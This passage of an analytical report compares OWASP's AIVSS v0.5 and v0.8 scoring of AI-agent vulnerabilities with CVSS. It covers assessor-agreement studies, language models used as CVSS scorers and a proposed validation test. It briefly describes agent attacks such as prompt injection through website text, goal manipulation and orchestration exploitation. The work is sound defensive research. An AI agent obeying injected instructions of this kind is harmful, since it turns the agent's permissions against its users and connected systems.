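Every score increased between version 0.5 and version 0.8. Supply chain risk rose the most, from 5.0 to 9.7, and goal manipulation rose from 3.0 to 7.1. The lowest score in version 0.8 equals the fourth-highest in version 0.5.

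Both the new formula and OWASP's higher factor scores contributed to the change. Across the ten examples, the factor scores add up to 51 in version 0.5 and 76.5 in version 0.8. Replacing the planning factor with a language factor accounts for only 1.5 points of the increase. The self-modification total rose from 0.5 to 5.0, even though the new rubric is stricter about agents that write to their own memory.

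The supply chain scenario hardly changed between drafts, but its factor sum rose from 1.0 to 6.5. In version 0.5, OWASP scored opacity, identity and multi-agent interaction at 0 because the agent's abilities mattered little to the attack. In version 0.8, it scored all three at 1, partly because the attacker inherits the agent's identity and the library may spread to other agents. Both readings are defensible, so the total depends heavily on what the assessor thinks each factor measures.

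Orchestration exploitation is the only example whose CVSS vector changed between drafts. In version 0.5, the attacker needed high privileges, and the attack had a low impact on the orchestrating agent's confidentiality and availability and no impact on the confidentiality of connected systems. In version 0.8, the attacker needs only low privileges, and all the impacts are high. Part of this change is a correction, since the scenarios in both drafts include leaked data. The new vector raised the CVSS score from 8.3 to 9.4 but made little difference to the new AIVSS score, which would have been 9.9 with the old vector.

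Combining each formula with each draft's inputs separates the effect of the formula from the effect of the new scores. These results use the printed sums from version 0.5 and the default threat multiplier:

| Formula | Factor and CVSS scores | Supply chain | Goal manipulation | Critical ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Version 0.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Average | Version 0.8 | 7.7 | 4.2 | 1 |
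| Uplift | Version 0.5 | 9.4 | 5.2 | 5 |
| Uplift | Version 0.8 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 7 |

The new formula accounts for nearly all of the rise in the supply chain risk score. Under the old averaging formula, the flaw would have scored well below its CVSS score even with the much higher factor sum. For goal manipulation, the new formula and the new factor scores contributed about equally.

The same change would affect findings scored with version 0.5. The reused payment authorisation in *Beyond the Mandate* has a CVSS score of 8.9 and a factor sum of 4.0. With the default multiplier, it scores 6.3 (Medium) under the old formula and, if the new list of factors gives the same sum, 9.3 (Critical) under the new one. A company can't safely convert its old results just by applying the new formula, because someone also has to score the replacement factor and check the others against the revised rubric.

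### What the repair cost

The scores run from 3.0 to 8.7 in version 0.5 and from 7.1 to 10.0 in version 0.8, a range about half as wide. The new formula fixed the supply chain score but made the categories harder to tell apart by score.

OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same severity band as equal, so bands are a fairer test than decimals of how well each version distinguishes the examples. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten examples, CVSS alone puts 36 in different bands, using the vectors from version 0.8. The printed scores separate 29 pairs in version 0.5 and 21 in version 0.8. Correcting the addition errors in version 0.5 lowers its count to 23, so by this measure its average was hardly better than version 0.8's method at telling the examples apart.

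After the corrections, the examples cluster at Medium in version 0.5, with seven ratings, and at Critical in version 0.8, also with seven. A team that reserves emergency work for Critical flaws would have no emergencies under version 0.5 and seven under version 0.8. For a single severe flaw, the error in version 0.5 is worse, because underrating a server takeover can leave it open to attackers for months. But too many Critical ratings could also delay the most important repairs for a team with hundreds of findings, because overrating lesser flaws takes staff away from the most dangerous one.

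The bunching comes from the size of the uplift. If OWASP halved the uplift in all ten examples, no score would fall below its CVSS score, and the results would range from 4.6 to 9.7. Four examples would be Critical, four High and two Medium, so 32 of the 45 pairs would fall in different severity bands. A threat multiplier of 0.50 already has almost the same effect in the formula. OWASP would need evidence to choose the right size for the uplift, but it could restore much of the separation without going back to an average.

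The ten examples may also exaggerate the problem. They describe serious attacks, mostly on very capable agents, and weren't chosen to represent an ordinary company's findings. Agents with fewer abilities would get smaller uplifts, so their scores would spread out more.

### Which changes came from comments

Neither the drafts nor any other known record links any of these changes to a particular comment. Version 0.8 came out after OWASP had received more than 1,000 comments, but that order doesn't show that the comments caused the changes. The public code repository adds little. A snapshot by Ecosyste.ms from 11 February, five weeks before the release, lists the last update as 3 January 2026. An issue or a set of meeting notes may still explain one of the decisions.

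The average is a likely target for criticism, because any reader could see that a host takeover had fallen to Medium. But the project's leaders had noticed this too, and could have replaced the average without outside prompting. In version 0.5, OWASP warned that the supply chain rating might surprise an analyst, and that the factor sum could rise as high as 10 if agents began to amplify real supply chain attacks.

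It is also unclear whether anyone reported the addition errors. All seven incorrect totals rose in version 0.8, although correcting the addition alone would have lowered them. The sum for tool misuse, for example, would have dropped from 8.5 to 7.0, but OWASP rescored the factors and it rose to 9.0. The errors may have disappeared only because OWASP rewrote the examples.

OWASP explains the threat multiplier's high default but gives no separate reason for cutting the value for unreported exploits to 0.50.

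OWASP dropped some useful warnings between versions 0.5 and 0.8. It rated the goal manipulation attack as highly complex and dependent on a user's active participation in both versions, but in version 0.5 it warned that these ratings could be too strict. It noted that very basic manipulation sometimes works, that agents may follow instructions they read on a website, and that any untrusted input can carry a prompt injection. If the attacker can do the damage alone, User Interaction should be None, which would raise the AIVSS score of the version 0.8 example from 7.1 to 8.6.

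The new explanation for cascading failures also contradicts its vector. OWASP now describes the first agent as uncompromised because it only passes on a harmful message, but the vector still rates that agent's loss of availability as High. Version 0.5 was consistent on this point because it described the immediate impact as a loss of availability.

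## Whether assessors agree and whether scores predict harm

A vulnerability scoring system should lead different assessors to the same score for the same flaw, and it should give high scores to flaws that do more damage or that attackers exploit more often. If every flaw got 9.0, assessors would agree perfectly, but the scores wouldn't help anyone decide what to fix. Researchers have tested CVSS on agreement and exploitation for years, while AIVSS has had one small agreement study and apparently no test of whether its scores predict damage.

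### How often human assessors agree

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to each score four flaws from a set of eight, using version 3.1. The researchers picked common types of flaw and focused on three metrics that experienced assessors often argue about, so the results probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole.

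Two of the flaws were cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a trusted website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click a link the attacker made. In the stored kind, the attacker leaves the code on the site, and it runs when anyone visits the page.

| Metric and flaw | Most common answer | Agreement coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction, stored scripting | Required, 58% | 0.02 |
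| User Interaction, reflected scripting | Required, 76% | 0.25 |
| Attack Vector, malicious PDF in Acrobat | Local, about 60% | 0.21 |
| Attack Vector, malicious PDF in Chrome | Network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| Attack Vector, intercepted banking app traffic | Network, about 60% | 0.75 |
| Scope, five flaws | Unchanged, about 60% | 0.04 to 0.08 |

A coefficient near 0 means the answers were about as scattered as random guesses, and 1 means everyone agreed. Answers that are close on the scale count as partial agreement. The banking app had a high coefficient because most people who didn't choose Network chose Adjacent, the next value on the scale.

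Two participants picked at random would have given the same answer only about 51% of the time on whether stored cross-site scripting requires user interaction. FIRST's published examples score it as Required because the victim has to visit the page. Nearly the same question arises with EchoLeak, where assessors have to decide whether an employee's use of Copilot counts as user interaction.

Participants' scores also often differed from their own earlier ones. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original set of flaws, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. The share that changed ranged from about a third for one flaw to just over half for another.

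Disputes over User Interaction and Scope can't fully explain those changes. With the National Vulnerability Database's other answers for the stored scripting flaw held fixed, every combination of those two metrics gives a score between 4.6 and 6.4, which is Medium. The 13 of 32 people who changed the flaw's severity band must therefore have changed other answers too, perhaps about how much harm it does.

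People who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate, but those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better. About 30% had never read the documents. This is a bad sign for AIVSS, which expects assessors to follow a long rubric for ten factors as well as the CVSS guidance.

The study also included two weaknesses that do no damage on their own, such as a missing browser setting that would make another attack harder. Both should score 0 under the rules, but fewer than 10% of participants gave either one a 0. One participant admitted choosing Physical as the Attack Vector just to get a low score. AIVSS assessors face the same temptation when they score poor logging.

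CVSS scoring involves more people at work than it did in the survey. Participants reported that ten people on average take part in an assessment, and 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. An organisation's scores may therefore be more consistent than one person's. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined organisations that score many flaws with identical descriptions, and found that some, such as Oracle, give those flaws consistent scores.

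Agreement between organisations is harder to achieve. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) compares its own CVSS version 3.1 answers with those of the organisations that assign CVE identifiers. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026), 140 of 176 answers match, or 79.5%. Similar reports give 78.4% for Siemens (2025), 83.1% for CISA (2025) and 85.3% for IBM (2025).

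Disagreement on a few metrics can change a flaw's severity band. For one flaw, HackerOne and the database agreed on five of the eight metrics. HackerOne rated the loss of confidentiality and integrity Low, but the database rated both High because the description listed no limiting factors. HackerOne's answers give a score of 6.3, which is Medium, while the database's answers give a High score.

### Whether version 4.0 is more consistent

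Version 4.0 removed Scope, which had the worst agreement in the study by Wunder and colleagues. It also added the Passive value for User Interaction, which fits stored cross-site scripting well. Both changes should reduce disagreement, but assessors can still differ over where one system ends and another begins.

There is little published evidence on the overall effect. Wunder's group at the German university FAU opened a survey on version 4 in May 2024 (*Survey on consistency of CVSSv4*, 2024). Two years later, the group's project page, *Consistency of CVSS*, still reported only version 3.1 results. Monen and Chisan's conference talk, *Ask Not Whether CVSSv3.1 and v4 Scores are Inconsistent* (2025), discussed inconsistencies in both versions.

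One scorer's habits can distort the published data. VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities, found that the database VulDB had published 49% of the CVEs with a version 4.0 score. VulDB consistently sets the impact on subsequent systems to None, which lowers nearly all of its scores. Without VulDB's entries, the distribution of severities is much like version 3's. The same habit would be especially misleading when scoring agents, because their tools act on other systems.

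Some of the new wording is also ambiguous. Jericho (2025), in *VulnCon Day 2 Errata & Taking Ben Edwards to Task*, objects to the Exploit Maturity value "Attacked", drawing on months of scoring vulnerabilities with version 4.0. An assessor may choose this value because someone has reported an attack, or because a toolkit makes attacks easy. A reader who takes the name literally may therefore think an attack has happened when it hasn't.

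Better tools may not solve the problem. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) had 389 people recruited online score a set of flaws, and tested a tool that highlights relevant keywords in the description. The tool didn't consistently improve accuracy, though it helped with some metrics, including Attack Complexity and Privileges Required. It could also make people more confident, which is a risk if their answers are no better. Practice did help, as participants improved on later tasks.

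### Whether high scores go to exploited flaws

Attackers exploit flaws with high CVSS scores more often than flaws with low ones, but the difference is too small to make the score a good predictor. The figures in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) imply that a flaw with a score of 7 or more was about 3.3 times as likely to be exploited as one with a lower score. Among flaws scoring 9.1 or more, only 6.1% were known to have been exploited, and two-thirds of all exploited flaws scored below 9.1.

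Older studies, which used earlier versions of CVSS and different records of attacks, also found a weak link between scores and exploitation. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) found that a Medium or High score raised the chance of exploitation by as little as 3% compared with a Low score, depending on the database. The first paper on EPSS, *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), found that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more would have covered only 25% of the exploited ones.

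*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared the methods with each other and found almost no agreement. It sorted each system's scores into bins and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.00 for CVSS and EPSS, and ranged from −0.01 to 0.00 for CVSS and three versions of an SSVC tree. These values overstate the disagreement, because two systems can rank flaws in much the same order and still get a low kappa if they use different parts of their scales. EPSS, for example, gives most flaws a very low probability.

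Defenders of CVSS reply that it was built to measure severity, not likelihood, as FIRST explicitly says. This is a good answer to the complaint that CVSS predicts exploitation badly. On this view, the weak link between CVSS scores and exploitation is a reason to use CVSS alongside EPSS or the KEV catalogue.

But the reply doesn't show that CVSS measures severity well. To test that, researchers would have to check whether exploited flaws with higher scores caused more harm than those with lower scores. The exploitation studies record whether attacks happened, not how much harm they did. The reply also matters less to people who use the score for something other than measuring severity. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants said that their workplace used CVSS to prioritise flaws, and 56% said that it used CVSS to assess risk.

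### Language models as assessors

Language models could make scoring faster and more uniform, since one model can apply the same instructions to every flaw. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) tested this on more than 31,000 CVEs. The study gave six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3) only each flaw's text description, asked for the eight version 3.1 Base metrics, and compared the answers with the published ones.

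The researchers left out the CVE identifiers because the models could use them to recall the official score. Accuracy rose sharply for that reason in a trial that included the identifiers. The table compares the models with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

| Metric | Most common answer | Weakest model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 73% | 79% | 89% |
| User Interaction | 63% | 75% | 89% |
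| Attack Complexity | 84% | 78% | 85% |
| Integrity | 37% | 56% | 78% |
| Scope | 68% | 69% | 77% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 56% | 76% |
| Privileges Required | 50% | 58% | 72% |
| Availability | 40% | 51% | 68% |

GPT-5 averaged 79% accuracy and was the best model on every metric except Attack Vector, where Gemini was slightly better. On Attack Complexity, GPT-5 barely beat the simple rule, and the other five models did worse. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get all eight metrics right for only about 15% of flaws. Its errors probably cluster on the harder flaws, so the real figure is likely higher.

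GPT-5 agreed with the published answers 79% of the time, about as often as two official scorers, the National Vulnerability Database and HackerOne, agree with each other. The comparison is rough because the database's report on HackerOne covers only 22 flaws, and the database's analysts can read more than a short description.

The models often got the same CVEs wrong. All six were wrong on availability for 28.7% of the CVEs. GPT-5 was wrong on 32%, so the other five also made roughly nine in ten of its errors. The paper's figures for Attack Complexity are inconsistent, because it reports that all six models were wrong on 17.9% of CVEs but that GPT-5 was wrong on only 15.3%.

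Shared errors limit what a team can gain by consulting several models. Jafarikhah and colleagues trained programs to combine the six sets of answers, but average accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 79.5% on the flaws used for that test. Accuracy on Scope improved most, by about three points. Discussion can catch some mistakes when human assessors make different ones, but when all six models make the same mistake, their agreement will make it look correct.

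The researchers blame vague descriptions, which often omit the privileges an attacker needs or the configuration the attack depends on. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect. Longer descriptions didn't improve accuracy, and adding the product name and type of weakness made little difference. They also asked GPT-4o to explain some of its mistakes, but a model's explanation of its errors may not describe what caused them.

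Some of the errors may be in the published scores. If six models independently rate a flaw's availability impact None and the software maker rated it High, the software maker could be wrong. To find out, experts would have to rescore a sample of the disputed flaws without seeing either score. Newer models are now available and may do better than these six, but no model can reliably infer a fact that the description leaves out.

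A model trained for the task can match the published scores more closely. In *Agentic VM*, Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller language model on vulnerability records, and it predicted missing CVSS metrics with 89.3% accuracy. But a model trained on a database also learns the habits of the analysts who scored it. If the analysts choose High whenever a description mentions no limits, the model will learn to do the same, and its accuracy will improve whether or not High is correct. Arifin and colleagues' system can send low-confidence predictions to a person, which is sensible but won't catch errors that the model makes confidently.

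Automated scoring is consistent partly because it repeats the same errors for everyone. If thousands of companies used one model, its mistake about a common type of flaw would appear in all their priority lists. For AIVSS, a model would also need information about the agent's permissions, memory and defences, which a public CVE description rarely includes.

### Agreement on AI-specific scales

*Beyond the Mandate*, by Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, includes the only known study of whether assessors agree when using AIVSS. The study used the averaging formula from version 0.5. Eight people from universities and industry assessed imagined threats to an agent payment protocol on the 11 CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores. Everyone rated the same five threats, and each person also rated one of two batches of ten, for a total of 25 threats and 120 ratings.

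Pairs of raters chose answers that led to the same severity band 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum values of 0.67, 0.70 or 0.80 for evaluations of agents, depending on how serious an error would be. The estimate just meets the strictest minimum, but the lower end of the interval is below all three.

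The result is encouraging, but several features of the study made agreement easier. The raters had stricter rules than OWASP provides, practised on two examples, and were told how each system was set up. They also didn't have to judge the defences, because the researchers assumed there were none. Averaging also helped, since a one-point disagreement about the CVSS score changes the final score by only about half a point.

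The study doesn't compare this agreement with agreement on CVSS scores alone, although the raters' answers would have allowed it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the ten extra factors made the raters more or less consistent.

Under the version 0.8 formula, the agent's factors barely change the score of a severe flaw, so assessors could give such a flaw similar scores even if they disagreed about those factors.

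Nobody seems to have measured agreement on the mitigation factor, but a similar scale gives some idea of what to expect. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases and differed by more than one level in only one. Many disagreements were about controls that were documented but had no visible enforcement mechanism. In AIVSS, a one-level disagreement about defences can move a severe flaw into a different severity band.

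No published study appears to have tested whether flaws with higher AIVSS scores do more damage or attract more attacks. OWASP's worked examples can't serve as that test because OWASP contributors wrote both the scenarios and the scores.

### A feasible test of AIVSS

A group the size of the AIVSS project could run such a test in a few months. It would need about 40 recorded attacks on agents, ranging from trivial to disastrous. These could come from companies and security exercises. For each one, the organisers would write a file describing the agent, its permissions, its defences and the flaw. They would leave out what happened next, because assessors might otherwise choose a score to match the damage.

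Eight teams would then score the incidents, using each method on half of them:

| Teams | Incidents 1 to 20 | Incidents 21 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A to D | CVSS v4.0 alone | AIVSS v0.8 |
| E to H | AIVSS v0.8 | CVSS v4.0 alone |

Every incident would get four scores under each method, and no team would see the same incident twice. Every team would use both methods, so a strict team would raise the scores for both. Individual raters can have a large effect on scores. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), the two-week period in which an agent's recorded interviews took place explained 1.4% of the variation in their ratings, and adding the rater's identity raised that to 16.2%.

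The teams using CVSS should fill in the Environmental metrics as well as the Base metrics. AIVSS accounts for the agent's surroundings, so comparing it with CVSS Base scores alone would unfairly favor AIVSS. At half an hour per incident, each team would need about 20 hours. The teams could score some of the incidents again a few months later to see how often their scores change.

A separate panel would rank the incidents by damage without seeing any scores. It could consider money lost, records exposed, hours of disruption and injuries. The panel should include people who bear the harm, such as patients or customers. Comparing incidents two at a time would be easier than putting a number on each. The organisers should publish how often the panel members agreed, since scores can't match an unreliable damage ranking.

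Luck complicates the ranking, because an attacker may have stopped early, or an injected instruction that usually fails may have worked on the first attempt. Where possible, the organisers could rebuild the system in isolation and repeat the attack, say, 50 times. They could then compare the scores with both the typical and the worst damage.

AIVSS compresses the scale, so the organisers shouldn't compare the spread of scores in points alone. A typical disagreement of 0.5 points under AIVSS would be 17% of the range that OWASP's ten examples cover in that system, while a disagreement of 0.9 points under CVSS would be only 12% of their range there. A fairer measure would be how often two teams put the same pair of incidents in the same order.

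The final step would be to calculate the rank correlation between each method's scores and the damage. With 40 incidents, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so a large advantage for either method would be detectable but a small one would not. If CVSS with Environmental metrics did as well as AIVSS, assessors could skip the ten factors. If AIVSS ranked the damage better but its scores varied more between teams, OWASP would have a good reason to keep the factors and tighten the rubric.

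The same data could help OWASP choose the constants in its formula. For example, OWASP could check whether halving the uplift makes the ranking match the damage more closely, then confirm the result on new incidents. But the test would include only attacks that took place, so it couldn't show whether 0.50 is the right threat multiplier for a flaw with no known exploit. To test that, OWASP would have to score flaws when people first report them and then track which ones attackers exploit.
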